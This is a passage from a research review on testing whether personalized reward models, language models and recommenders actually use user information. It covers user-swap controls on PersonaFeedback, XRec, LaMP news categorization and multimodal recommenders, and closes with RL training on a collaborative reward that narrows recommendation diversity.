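A benchmark can be designed so that a reward model without user information gets exactly 50% of pairs right. Each pair of responses appears twice, once for a user who prefers the first response and once for a user who prefers the second. The model scores the two responses the same way both times, so it is right exactly once. P-SOUPS, with its opposed simulated users, comes close to this design, and the generic model in Dong and colleagues' experiments scored 51% on it. *Personalized RewardBench* has only one user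 per question, so balancing its pairs this way would require finding a second person who wants the opposite answer to the same question.

### With the full persona and with none

*PersonaFeedback* tests the same language models with a full written persona and without one. Its 8,298 test pairs cover 200 fictional people. Each persona describes the person's job, personality, habits and tastes. Nine human judges decided which of two responses suited the person better and was more helpful. In easy pairs, the losing response is more general or doesn't fit the person. In medium and hard pairs, both responses are tailored to some degree, and the judges agreed less on the hard ones.

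The full persona improved accuracy on every task. Models given snippets retrieved from the user's stored memories usually did about as well as models with no user information. All the models were off-the-shelf language models that had never trained with personas, so the problem with masked histories does not arise.

A separate test in the same paper gives a rough floor for each difficulty level. The researchers used QRM, a reward model that scores general qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and counted how often the winning response had the higher score. The table compares this with GPT-4.1's accuracy when given the persona, on questions written for a particular person.

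| Level | Higher helpfulness score wins | Higher verbosity score wins | GPT-4.1 with persona | GPT-4.1's gain over 50% | GPT-4.1's gain over helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 84% | 90.6% | 40.6 points | 12.6 points |
| Medium | 71% | 70% | 76.5% | 26.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Hard | 65% | 61% | 69.1% | 19.1 points | 4.1 points |

At every level, GPT-4.1 loses at least two thirds of its lead over guessing. On easy pairs, always choosing the more verbose response would come within seven points of GPT-4.1. The gain shrinks as the pairs get harder, but some of that decline must come from the human judges, since nobody can reliably predict a choice that people disagree on.

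This is only an approximate floor, because QRM and GPT-4.1 are different models. The paper also does not specify whether QRM had the persona when it scored helpfulness. QRM's ordinary accuracy with the persona was 76.8%, 71.2% and 65.2%, almost the same as its accuracy using the helpfulness score alone, so either the persona was in the input both times or QRM made little use of it.

In the benchmark's training experiment, researchers trained three small reward models on about 3,600 pairs chosen for general helpfulness, then trained them again with 10,000 extra pairs in which only the chosen response used a persona. The extra pairs raised accuracy by 17 to 52 points at the easy level, about 7 at the medium level and 2 to 4 at the hard level. The easy test pairs most resemble the extra training pairs, so the models seem to have learned mostly to recognize a personalized answer, and much less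 to tell which of two personalized answers suits a given person. The second round also used more training data, so even the small gain on hard pairs may not come from the personas.

### Swapping parameters on XRec

The other control gives a model another user's information. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* applies it to a set of personalized reward models on XRec, a benchmark in which a language model explains why a product or place would suit a particular user. The benchmark covers Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews, and each case has a reference explanation that reflects what the user wrote.

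Here the reward models select outputs in a best-of-N setting. A language model, Qwen2.5 7B, writes N = 64 candidate explanations with a summary of the user in its prompt. The reward model scores all 64, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. ROUGE-L then measures how closely that explanation matches the reference, using the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If the reference is "the quiet café suits remote workers" and the candidate is "a quiet café for remote workers", the sequence is "quiet café remote workers". It covers four of the six words in each text, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

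For each user, the researchers generated candidates for up to eight earlier interactions and paired them, treating the candidate closer to the user's reference as the preferred one. PAL uses these pairs to represent the user's taste as a blend of a few prototype tastes shared by all users, and gives higher scores to responses closer to that blend. VPL encodes the pairs as a vector, GPO uses them as examples, PReF and LoRe fit weights to them, and SynthesizeMe writes a persona from them. The researchers' own ranker uses no preference pairs and instead takes as input the generating model's internal representations of the task, the user's profile and the candidate.

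| Selector | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.2690 | 0.1957 | 0.1743 |
| The researchers' ranker | 0.2641 | 0.1906 | 0.1685 |
| VPL | 0.2628 | 0.1916 | 0.1697 |
| PReF | 0.2598 | 0.1791 | 0.1526 |
| PAL | 0.2596 | 0.1902 | 0.1614 |
| LoRe | 0.2503 | 0.1798 | 0.1544 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.1962 | 0.1687 | 0.1381 |

The researchers then gave each user another user's fitted parameters or examples. This changed the ROUGE-L of the selected explanations by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including their own ranker. The result probably doesn't cover SynthesizeMe, which prompts a ready-made model instead of training one. SynthesizeMe chose almost at random, so its score approximates that of random selection. The ranker beat it by 0.068 on Amazon, 0.022 on Yelp and 0.030 on Google, so the largest effect of a swap was between 1% and 4% of the ranker's advantage, depending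 on the dataset. The trained methods learned something useful, but nearly all of it was the same for every user.

GPO came first, and the researchers describe it as dependent on labelled examples from each user. But its lead over their ranker was 0.005 to 0.006, at least six times the largest effect of a swap, so it would have kept most of that lead with another user's examples. The examples probably work as demonstrations of the task.

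### Do the methods ignore the user, or is there little to use?

The researchers favour the second explanation. The model that writes the candidates already has the user's profile in its prompt, so all 64 explanations are tailored to the user before any selector sees them. The selector then only has to find the candidate whose wording is closest to the reference, and it can learn the usual style of XRec references without knowing whose they are. The researchers could easily test this by giving the writing model another user's profile, but they don't report doing so. If the candidates then matched the references much less well, the personalization would be happening during writing, as they suggest.

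Earlier results partly support the view that the XRec task explains why swapping users made little difference. LoRe and PReF both learned the opposing preferences of simulated users, so the task is the more likely explanation for them. GPO did barely better than guessing on P-SOUPS, where separate models for each user did well, so it may have failed to use the user information in XRec even if there was some. The evidence for VPL falls between these cases. The experiments trained the methods differently, which makes the comparison loose, and eight past interactions may have been too few for any of the methods.

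Average ROUGE-L alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because it could stay the same after a swap whether a method ignores the user or responds by selecting different candidates that match the references equally well on average. The share of cases in which the selected candidate changed would distinguish them. A positive control would also help, such as a test in which half the users have short references and the other half have long ones. If a swap still made no difference, the problem would lie in the methods.

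*Rethinking Personalized Generation* also provides a check on the scores that general reward models get without a profile. Another of its tests uses LaMP-QA questions and the reference answers that accompany *Personalized RewardBench*. Two of the models tested, InternLM2 7B and Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, had picked the chosen response in 66 to 75% of that benchmark's pairs. When these two and two other general reward models had to select from 64 candidates, none did better on ROUGE-L than picking a candidate at random. All 64 candidates came from the same prompt, so none had instructions to avoid what the user wanted. The models' success on the pairs may therefore depend heavily on how the researchers produced the rejected responses. However, the test had only 77 to 108 questions per domain, and ROUGE-L rewards shared wording, so a selector could choose better answers without raising the score.

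## Swapping reading histories: the user or the topic

Giving each user someone else's information changed almost nothing on XRec, but the same kind of swap lowered a language model's accuracy by 10.1 points on a news task. Such a swap changes the topic as well as the person, so Romanova and colleagues repeated it with replacement histories increasingly similar in content to the user's own, and most of the loss disappeared.

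### The task and the model

The news task comes from LaMP, a benchmark of seven personalized language tasks (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023). The users are journalists who wrote for HuffPost, and the model has to sort one of a journalist's articles into one of 15 categories. The history consists of other articles by the same journalist, so it records what a person writes about, not what they read.

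Romanova and colleagues evaluated their models on 1,605 articles by 323 journalists, about five each. This version of the data is split by time, and 314 of the 323 journalists also appear in the 8,000 training examples. Always choosing the most common category would be right 47.6% of the time.

A frozen language model, Qwen 2.5 with three billion parameters, gives the answer, but it does not read the history as text. A frozen encoder turns each of six past articles, without their category labels, into an embedding. A small trainable network then combines the six embeddings with the current article and condenses them into eight vectors, Z. The system places these vectors in front of the prompt and also feeds them into nine of the language model's 36 layers:

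h′ = h + tanh(α) · W · attention(h, Z).

Here, h is the layer's internal state, attention(h, Z) is the information the layer draws from the eight vectors, W is a trained matrix, and α is a trained gate that controls how much of this information gets through. Romanova and colleagues trained the system three times with different random seeds. For each swap, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the history.

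### From a random user to a near copy

The random-user swap shuffles the histories among the 323 journalists and reshuffles until nobody has their own. A single shuffle leaves one person with their own history on average, so this rule hardly affects the random swap. It matters much more for the similar-user swap, which chooses the assignment that maximizes total similarity between each journalist's own history and its replacement. Without the rule, the best assignment would give everyone their own history back.

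Similarity here is the cosine between the average embeddings of two histories, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The similar-user swap raised the mean cosine from 0.834 to 0.900. Each history could go to only one person, so some journalists got a poor match, and the worst pair had a cosine of 0.806.

A synthetic history can come closer to the target history than any real person's. To build one, the researchers took the 400 articles by other journalists that were nearest to the target history. They then picked six, one at a time, always adding the article that brought the average embedding closest to the target's. In the hardest version, each article must also have the same category as the article in the same position in the target history. These label-matched histories draw on 5.8 different journalists on average.

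| History given to the model | Cosine with own history | Accuracy | Gap to own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 1 | 79.4% | |
| Synthetic, matched on category labels | 0.941 | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| Synthetic, as close as possible | 0.948 | 78.2% | 1.2 points |
| Synthetic, aimed at a cosine of 0.90 | 0.90 | 75.8% | 3.5 points |
| Similar user's | 0.900 | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| Random user's | 0.834 | 69.2% | 10.1 points |
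| None, masked at evaluation | | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| None, separately trained no-history model | | 77.1% | 2.3 points |

The two histories with a cosine of 0.90 reduce the model's accuracy by almost the same amount, although one is the work of a single journalist and the other is pieced together from several writers. Accuracy seems to depend on how close the content is, not on whether one person wrote it all.

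The 0.9-point advantage that remains after label matching is hard to interpret. A bootstrap over seeds and users gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points, but an interval based on the three seeds alone runs from −0.3 to 2.1. Even if the advantage is real, it could come from subject matter more specific than the 15 categories, from writing style, or from the coherence of a real person's work.

Swapping one or two of the six articles in the history changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points, regardless of the kind of replacement, while swapping four for a random user's articles lowered it by 4.5 points. A test that replaces a single record may therefore not show how much a model relies on the history as a whole.

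### Category labels without the articles

With only the six category labels as a history, the model was right 76.7% of the time when the labels were the journalist's own and 68.0% when they were a random journalist's. That 8.7-point gap is 86% of the random-swap gap. The model was never trained on histories made of labels.

The benefit of a history also depends on whether it contains the correct category. For the 850 of 1,605 articles whose correct category appears among the journalist's six past articles, the journalist's own history did 9.7 points better than a masked one. For the other 755, it did 0.7 points worse. Compared with a similar user's history, the journalist's own did 9.6 points better when only it contained the correct category, and 4.6 points worse when only the similar user's did.

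Category does not fully explain the advantage of a journalist's own history. For 572 articles, neither history contained the right category. The paper gives no figure for these, but its other figures imply that the model still scored about four points higher with the journalist's own history. Finer subject matter might explain this, or the model may have identified journalists from its training data and used what it had learned about their usual subjects. That would help, because predicting each journalist's most frequent category in the training data is right 67.5% of the time.

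The 86% figure should not be carried over to reward models, because in news categorization the answer is itself a topic, so the topics in a user's history bear directly on it. The topics of a user's past questions are less useful for predicting which of two answers to a new question they will like.

### Two ways of having no history

The last two rows of the table both describe a model without a history, but their accuracies differ by 2.6 points. The no-history model has the same architecture and training examples as the personalized one, so it is a population baseline matched on capacity and data.

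The personalized model probably does worse than the no-history model when its history is masked because it could rely on past articles during training, while the no-history model had to learn subtler cues from the current article. The 4.8-point drop therefore measures how much the personalized model depends on the history. The 2.3-point gain, which was similar for all three seeds (2.1, 2.1 and 2.6 points), is a better estimate of the history's value.

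A random history did worse than no history, scoring 5.3 points below the masked history and 7.9 below the no-history model. In training, the history always belonged to the author of the article, so the model learned to rely on it. As an invented example, suppose the text of an article about a footballer's divorce favors sport over entertainment at odds of 3 to 2. A history full of sports articles might multiply those odds by four, making them 6 to 1. A stranger's history full of entertainment articles would instead divide them by four, making them 3 to 8, and the model would wrongly choose entertainment. Harm of this kind accounts for 78% of the 10.1-point gap between own and random histories, so here too the swap penalty far exceeds the real gain.

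Synthetic histories did better than no history. The label-matched ones, made of articles that other people wrote, beat the no-history model by about 1.4 points, roughly 60% of the 2.3-point gain. Choosing those articles requires knowing the user's own, so synthetic histories can't replace a user's data. But the result means that much of the benefit comes from content that many journalists share.

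The same language model, with no training on the task and no history, scored 60.7%. The personalized model scored 18.7 points higher than this generic model and 2.3 points higher than the population baseline, so about 12% of the gain remains when the comparison is with the population baseline. Some of the other 88% probably comes from learning the list of labels during training.

### Journalists the model has not met

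Nearly all the journalists in the main experiment also appeared in training, so the model could have used a history to identify its owner, as annotator models did with rare demographic profiles. To test this, Romanova and colleagues split the 323 journalists into two halves, trained three models on each half, and evaluated every model on both. The table gives the advantage of the user's own history in points, with 95% intervals.

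| Compared with | Seen in training | Not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Masked history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Synthetic, as close as possible | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Synthetic, label-matched | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

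For journalists outside the training set, a random swap still lowered the score by 7.9 points, although their own histories were barely better than a masked one. In the main experiment, masking overstated the gain by 2.6 points. If it did the same here, a no-history model would have beaten the personalized one on new journalists, but this is a guess because the researchers did not train a no-history model on these halves.

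Another experiment fits the idea that histories act as IDs. Romanova and colleagues trained models with each journalist's history always replaced by that of the same similar user. These models reached 78.9% accuracy, almost as good as the 79.4% with the correct histories. When these models then received the journalists' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. Each replacement history went to only one journalist, so it could identify that journalist as well as the journalist's own history could. But the models might instead have learned what the similar user's articles imply about the journalist's, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

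Some evidence points the other way. The researchers also gave the histories as plain text to a language model that had not been trained on the task. It scored 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with none and 58.3% with a random user's. This model could not have memorized these journalists unless HuffPost articles were in its original training data, yet it did 2.3 points better with the user's own history than with a similar user's. The paper gives no confidence interval for this difference. The average similar user is only a moderately close match, so the difference could arise because the user's own history matches the topic more precisely, without any effect of personal taste.

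An average close to zero might also hide a few journalists who benefit a great deal. Each journalist had only about five test articles, so individual differences are mostly noise, even though the tenth of journalists with the largest effects accounted for 51% of the total difference between own and random histories. Romanova and colleagues redrew every journalist's results from the pooled results of all journalists, which removes any real difference between people. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.758 in the redrawn data and 0.761 in the real data. Effects were spread slightly more widely in the real data in every run, so some real differences may exist, but five articles per person are too few to identify which journalists differ.

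### Answers in the wrong format

A swap can lower accuracy by changing the format of the model's answers, independently of the user or the topic. If an unfamiliar history makes the model write "an article about sport" instead of the bare label, a scorer may count a correct answer as wrong. Romanova and colleagues therefore counted an answer as valid only if the whole output matched one of the labels, and reported the share of valid answers beside the accuracy. That share was at least 99.6% in every row of the main table, so format cannot explain the accuracy gaps there.

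The check did matter for another comparison, between the full model and a simpler version with only the vectors in front of the prompt. Before the researchers corrected their scoring program, it understated the simpler version's accuracy by 4.5 points on a test subset but scored the full model correctly. This inflated the difference between the two from 6.25 to 10.75 points.

On LaMP's product-rating task, the untrained language model predicted how many stars a reviewer gave. Its average error was 0.75 stars with no history, 1.03 with the reviewer's own history and 1.57 with a random reviewer's. The histories raised the error mainly by making the model fail more often to output a number in the right range. Among valid answers, the error stayed between 0.67 and 0.72. Comparing only the two histories could therefore overstate how much the model learned from the reviewer's own.

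### Tasks where the swap changed nothing

Romanova and colleagues ran the random swap on four more LaMP tasks with the trained model. Higher is better for every measure except the rating error, where lower is better.

| Task and measure | Own history | Masked history | Random user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper the user cites, accuracy | 67.1% | 67.6% | 67.0% |
| Product rating, average error in stars | 0.436 | 0.447 | 0.446 |
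| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.186 |
| Titles of research papers, ROUGE-1 | 0.501 | 0.497 | 0.501 |

ROUGE-1 measures the single-word overlap between the generated text and the user's real text. All the differences are about as large as the variation between seeds, so the researchers had no gap to break down by topic and did not build similar-user swaps for these tasks.

These tasks may still hold useful information about the user despite the lack of a gap. Salemi and colleagues found large gains from histories on the citation task. On their time-based test set, a small fine-tuned model scored 62.8% without a history and 71.4% when it could retrieve the most relevant of the user's past papers. The model in the swap experiment had six fixed papers compressed into eight vectors, which may have lost information the task needed. Compression is not the only possible explanation,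 though, because plain-text histories did not help the untrained model on the two tasks where the researchers tried them.

The main results come from a single task, news categorization, which LaMP's developers have since replaced with movie tagging. In movie tagging, a model predicts which of 15 tags a user gave a film. Romanova and colleagues tried this task with one seed and 692 films, all tagged by users outside the training set. Accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 50.3% with a synthetic one, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with a masked one. The user's own history was no better than a stranger's, though both were better than a masked one. The study did not include a separately trained model without histories, so the five-point gain over the masked history may only show that masking hurts accuracy.

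The short histories may have hidden a larger benefit, since the swap experiment used six past articles and the average journalist in the first version of LaMP had over 300. All the main models also share one training recipe, and the recipe can affect the penalty for a swap. A smaller language model trained for a tenth as many steps at a higher learning rate showed almost no penalty for any swap, but the same model lost 12.8 points with a random history when trained with the main recipe. The intervals for new journalists are wide enough to include an advantage of up to two points for a journalist's own history over a similar user's, about as large as the gain over the no-history model in the main experiment.

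### Earlier random-history comparisons on LaMP

Several earlier studies compared users' own histories with random ones, but they used "random" in two senses. In the first version of LaMP, it meant a random item from the user's own history. On the news task, for journalists absent from training, one such article raised accuracy from 67.4% to 69.9%, and a tuned selection of articles raised it to 76.3%. The baseline seems to be a model fine-tuned without histories, which is the right reference. But a random article by a sports journalist is still probably about sport, so the gains include the effect of topic.

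The current version of the paper also reports results using a random item from any user's history. The table covers four tasks for new users, and its last column uses the item ranked most relevant by the better of two search methods.

| Task and measure | No history | Random item, any user | Random item, own | Most relevant item, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 46.8% | 44.2% | 49.7% | 53.6% |
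| Citation choice, accuracy | 51.8% | 53.9% | 59.8% | 68.8% |
| Email subject lines, ROUGE-1 | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.586 |
| Titles of research papers, ROUGE-1 | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.440 |

On movie tagging, the user's own item beat a stranger's by 5.5 points but beat no history by only 2.9, because the stranger's item did worse than no history. On email subject lines, a stranger's email provided 88% of the gain from a random email of the user's own, probably because any email with its subject line shows the model what a subject line looks like. Neither baseline is always the right one, so a study needs both no history and a stranger's history. Even then, the gap between the user's own items and a stranger's combines the effects of person and topic. The last column shows the effect of topic, which on the citation task was large: choosing a relevant item instead of a random one from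 the same user added nine points, more than the difference between the user's own random item and a stranger's.

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) includes the news task in its evaluation of a method that gives each user a small set of personal model weights. For the 100 most active journalists, the model without personal weights scored 78.7% with no history, 78.5% with a random history from outside the user's own, and 82.0 to 83.2% with the most relevant of the journalist's own articles. The gain of 3.3 to 4.5 points over no history is credible, but it does not show that the model learned anything about the journalist beyond the subjects they cover.

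Their paper also tests the reverse of a similar-user swap, keeping the user and changing the topic. They limited each user's history to the 100 items least related to the current task. On titles of research papers, retrieved history had raised ROUGE-1 from 0.476 to 0.505, but with unrelated items the score fell back to 0.475. On rewriting tweets in the user's own style, unrelated items kept about a third of the gain, scoring 0.543 compared with 0.527 without a history and 0.571 with relevant items. A person's way of writing tweets carries over from one subject to another, so this task seems to contain more of what personalization is meant to capture.

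*Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization of Large Language Models* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is the closest earlier attempt to separate topic from person. The researchers gave the model the most relevant item from other users' histories, which improved two of six tasks and worsened four. Relevant items from the user's own history helped on almost all six. They concluded that personal information matters more than topic. However, they searched for the other users' item in a random sample only as large as an average user's history. A football writer's own articles include many more close matches for a new football article than a random sample of the same size does, so the other users' items were probably less relevant as well as less personal. The synthetic histories are built by searching all the other users' articles, which avoids this problem.

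Wu and colleagues also found that past outputs alone, such as a user's earlier movie tags without the film descriptions, worked at least as well as complete histories for tagging movies and generating research paper titles. This resembles the result with category labels on the news task. Past tags show which tags a person tends to use, but also what kinds of film the person watches, so another viewer with the same tastes in film would have much the same past tags.

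LaMP is still widely used. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) calls it the standard testbed for personalizing language models through their prompts, and *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) reports results on LaMP's time-based validation sets, where the same people appear in training and evaluation. Part of a method's gain on those sets can come from recognizing people it saw in training. LaMP's user-based split prevents this, and adding a similar-user swap to that split would only require computing similarities between histories the benchmark already supplies.

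## Recommender systems: per-user weights that matter to the model but not to the result

On the news task, using a stranger's history lowered accuracy far more than using the user's own history raised it. Zheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in recommender systems, but there the personal information is a short list of learned weights, and they traced much of the loss from swapping users' weights to the model's architecture.

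### Six ways to weight pictures, sound and text

A multimodal recommender ranks items such as short videos by who watched what and by their content, including images, sound and text. Some systems give each user a separate weight for each of these modalities, on the theory that one viewer chooses videos by the picture and another by the caption. *A Multi-modal Modeling Framework for Cold-start Short-video Recommendation* (2024) describes one such system, M3CSR, which runs on a video app with around a billion users.

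To test the idea, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt six ways of producing the weights on top of one shared model. It scores item i for user u as

score(u, i) = p_u · q_i + b_i + Σ_m w_{u,m} · s_m(u, i).

The vectors p_u and q_i each hold 64 numbers, which the model learns from viewing records, and b_i is the item's general appeal. The term s_m is a content score for modality m, and w_{u,m} is the weight that user u gives it. The six modules that produce the weights are:

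- a free table with one entry per user and modality;
- a low-rank version that learns eight numbers per user;
- an attention gate that computes the weights from p_u;
- a hypernetwork, a small neural network that also computes them from p_u;
- decoupled copies of the attention gate and the hypernetwork, which read a private user vector instead of p_u.

The baseline shares only its modality weights across users, with one learned weight per modality. Each user still has their own p_u, so the baseline recommends different videos to different people. Every per-user module starts training with weights identical to the baseline's.

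For the swap test, the researchers froze each trained model and gave every user the weights of another user from the same tenth of the activity ranking. Active and inactive users have different p_u vectors whatever their tastes, so a swap between them would mix the effect of activity with that of taste. The researchers averaged five random swaps, and using 20 changed the penalty by at most 0.11 points.

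Three of the datasets log short-video viewing: Tsinghua ShortVideo (4,099 users), KuaiRand-27K (27,285 users, who saw videos chosen at random) and MicroLens-100K (100,000 users). The fourth, Amazon-Baby, contains reviews of baby products by 4,382 shoppers. For video, the measure of preference is the share of each video the user watched. The researchers trained on the earliest third of each user's history and tested on the latest third, with five random seeds.

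### A large swap penalty and no gain

The table gives results in points of pairwise accuracy for the attention gate.

| Dataset | One global weight against no content | Attention gate against global weight | Swap penalty | Decoupled gate against global weight | Decoupled swap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua ShortVideo | +1.89 | +0.44 | 1.20 | −0.70 | 0.43 |
| KuaiRand-27K | +3.61 | −0.69 | 4.64 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
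| MicroLens-100K | +3.50 | −1.25 | 1.29 | −1.55 | 0.88 |
| Amazon-Baby | +6.97 | −0.76 | 0.28 | −1.29 | 0.15 |

KuaiRand-27K shows the mismatch most clearly. Adding content with one global weight raised accuracy by 3.61 points. Letting the attention gate set the weights for each user reduced that gain by 0.69 points, to 2.92. Swapping the weights then lowered accuracy by 4.64 points, or 128% of the original content gain, leaving the model 1.72 points below one that ignores content. From the swap test alone, a reader would conclude that the gate had learned strong personal preferences.

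No module beat the global weight on all three video datasets and all three metrics (pairwise accuracy and two measures of ranking quality). On MicroLens-100K and Amazon-Baby, all six modules did worse than the global weight on every metric. The main exception was the hypernetwork on KuaiRand-27K, which gained 0.29 points of pairwise accuracy (not significant) and 0.88 on NDCG, a ranking score that gives more credit for good items near the top. Its decoupled copy kept small, significant gains on all three metrics, but swapping users' weights changed its pairwise accuracy by only 0.01 points. A gain that remains after the swap doesn't depend on who the user is, so Zheng and colleagues attribute it to capacity.

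### How a shared user vector inflates the penalty

The attention gate computes its weights from p_u, the same vector used in the rest of the score. Training adjusts p_u for both uses at once, so the weights and the collaborative part of the score (p_u · q_i) can come to depend on each other without the weights reflecting any user preference for pictures or text.

In an invented example, a user prefers video A to video B, and A's content score is higher by 1. The gated model might learn a collaborative score 0.2 lower for A and a content weight of 0.5 for this user, so it correctly scores A higher by 0.3. If that weight is replaced with another user's weight of 0.1, A scores 0.1 lower and the model picks B. A model with a global weight of 0.3 could learn a collaborative score 0.1 higher for A, which puts A ahead by 0.4. Both models rank the videos correctly, but only the gated one fails when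 users' weights are swapped.

The decoupled copies test this explanation. On KuaiRand-27K, giving the gate its own user vector cut the swap penalty from 4.64 points to 0.02 for attention and from 3.15 to 0.01 for the hypernetwork, but neither gate then clearly beat the global weight. On Tsinghua ShortVideo, the hypernetwork's penalty fell only from 1.06 to 0.68, and on MicroLens-100K the attention gate kept more than two thirds of its penalty. The shared vector therefore explains nearly all of the penalty on KuaiRand-27K and part of it on Tsinghua ShortVideo and MicroLens-100K. Amazon-Baby had little penalty to begin with. Its users have sparse histories, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that their p_u vectors carry too little information about identity to inflate the test.

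The remaining penalty has two possible explanations. The decoupled gate still trains together with p_u, so the two can adapt to each other even without a shared input. Or users may really differ slightly, by less than the error in estimating their weights, in which case the calculation in the first section predicts this combination of a swap penalty and a loss against the shared model. Freezing the global-weight model and then training only the per-user weights would distinguish these explanations, since p_u could no longer adapt.

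Zheng and colleagues trained every module with the same settings, without tuning each one, and with only a very weak penalty on large weights. The modules consistently did worse than the shared model, which suggests too little shrinkage, as in Eldagla and colleagues' test on new users. The audit is strong evidence that these modules, trained this way, add nothing, but weaker evidence that viewers have no modality preferences.

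The capacity control has a similar limit. The researchers built a shared module the same size as the hypernetwork, but gave it the item's content instead of the user's vector. It lost 2.84 points on Tsinghua ShortVideo and 3.75 on MicroLens-100K, and on KuaiRand-27K its pairwise accuracy held steady while its ranking scores collapsed. Their conclusion that the simple global weight is not a weak baseline is fair, but a control that trains this badly can't show how much a module of the same size would gain if it trained well.

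Other checks support the main result. When LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, replaced the shared model, the attention gate scored 0.41 points below the global weight on Tsinghua ShortVideo and still had a swap penalty of 0.76. The least active users did not benefit from per-user weights either. But M3CSR was built for new videos, not new users, and the audit doesn't report results by the age of the video. Content should matter most for a video that nobody has watched yet, so it remains unclear whether the result holds for new videos.

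The six modules are also reimplementations, and at least one matches its published system only loosely. Zheng and colleagues cite *Modality Reliability Guided Multimodal Recommendation* (Dong, Song and colleagues, 2025) as an example of per-user weighting, but its equations give a weight vector to each item, not to each user. Dong and colleagues raise the related concern that weights trained only to improve the ranking may act as extra parameters instead of measuring how reliable each modality is.

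### The planted signal and the proposed standard

As a positive control, Zheng and colleagues assigned each user a random preferred modality and scaled up that modality's content score with a strength α between 0.25 and 1. They then used AUC-ROC to measure how well the learned weights identified the assigned modality.

| Dataset | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua ShortVideo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
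| KuaiRand-27K | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| MicroLens-100K | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Amazon-Baby | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The swap penalty also rose with α, from 0.35 to 3.0 points. On real data from the three video datasets, the same module (the free table) had a penalty of 0.11 to 0.13 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the null result reflects an absent signal. But the weakest planted preference was undetectable on MicroLens-100K and Amazon-Baby, so a real preference of that size could have gone unnoticed there.

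A more basic weakness of the control is that, as the paper describes it, the researchers changed the content scores that the model receives, not how long users watched. The weights could respond to the larger scores even if viewing behavior contained no such preference. Changing the viewing records to match the planted taste, as Eldagla and colleagues did with choices in PRISM, would be closer to the real problem. The paper also reports only the recovery of the planted modality and the swap penalty, in a single run. It does not report the control's gain over the global weight, which is the result that needs calibrating.

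The audit proposes that a claim of useful per-user weighting should require a statistically significant gain over the global weight on at least two independent datasets, with the swap result reported beside it. Researchers should also plant a signal before they trust a null result. The hypernetwork fails this standard because it shows gains on only one dataset. Requiring two datasets guards against lucky results, but it could also reject a real preference that exists in just one population, so it suits general claims about a method better than decisions about a single product.

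### A personalized scorer that passes

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where information about the user clearly improves the result. The model is SASRec, a small recommender that reads a shopper's past purchases in order and scores every item in the catalog as the possible next one. The data are Amazon reviews of beauty products (15,750 test users, 7,819 items) and sports products (19,679 users, 10,052 items). The measure is the top-10 hit rate, the share of users whose actual next item is among the model's ten highest-ranked items.

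SASRec's hit rate was 6.95% on Beauty and 3.81% on Sports. When every user received the same ranking, ordered by each item's average score, the rates fell to 1.30% and 1.93%. These drops of 5.7 and 1.9 percentage points are large compared with the standard errors, which are about 0.2 points or less. If the generic model is a random ranking, which would hit about 0.1% of the time, the share of SASRec's gain that survives this control is 83% on Beauty and 51% on Sports.

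This test is easier to pass than the audit's. The shared ranking contains no information about the user, while the audit's global-weight model keeps each user's p_u, so the audit tests whether a second layer of personalization adds anything to the first. The shared ranking may also be a weak baseline because it averages the personalized scorer's output instead of coming from a model trained to serve everyone. As with the journalists' histories, part of the gain must come from topic, here the kind of product a person buys.

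### Training a language model on the scorer

Li and colleagues then used SASRec's scores as rewards for a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model, which recommends an item by generating its identifier. The model, already trained on purchase histories, was trained further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. It proposes 16 items for a user, and GRPO makes the items that score above the group's average more likely. To see whether different users still got different recommendations, the researchers counted the distinct items that appeared first in anyone's list. The table shows results for identifiers built from item descriptions.

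| Recommender | Beauty: hit rate | Beauty: distinct first items | Sports: hit rate | Sports: distinct first items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec ranking directly | 0.0695 | 3,407 | 0.0381 | 1,356 |
| Language model before reinforcement learning | 0.0851 | 1,317 | 0.0473 | 840 |
| Trained on SASRec's full score | 0.0843 | 837 | 0.0418 | 169 |
| Trained on the item's average score only | 0.0318 | 32 | 0.0306 | 15 |
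| Trained on the user-specific remainder | 0.0813 | 1,830 | 0.0433 | 699 |
| Trained on the remainder, rescaled per item | 0.0818 | 1,915 | 0.0464 | 1,652 |

Training on a personalized reward made the recommendations less personal. The hit rate on Beauty barely changed, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this. But for users whose next item was moderately popular, the hit rate fell by 9% to 56% across the four combinations of dataset and identifier type. Training on random rewards left the number of distinct first items almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the loss of variety under the personalized reward.

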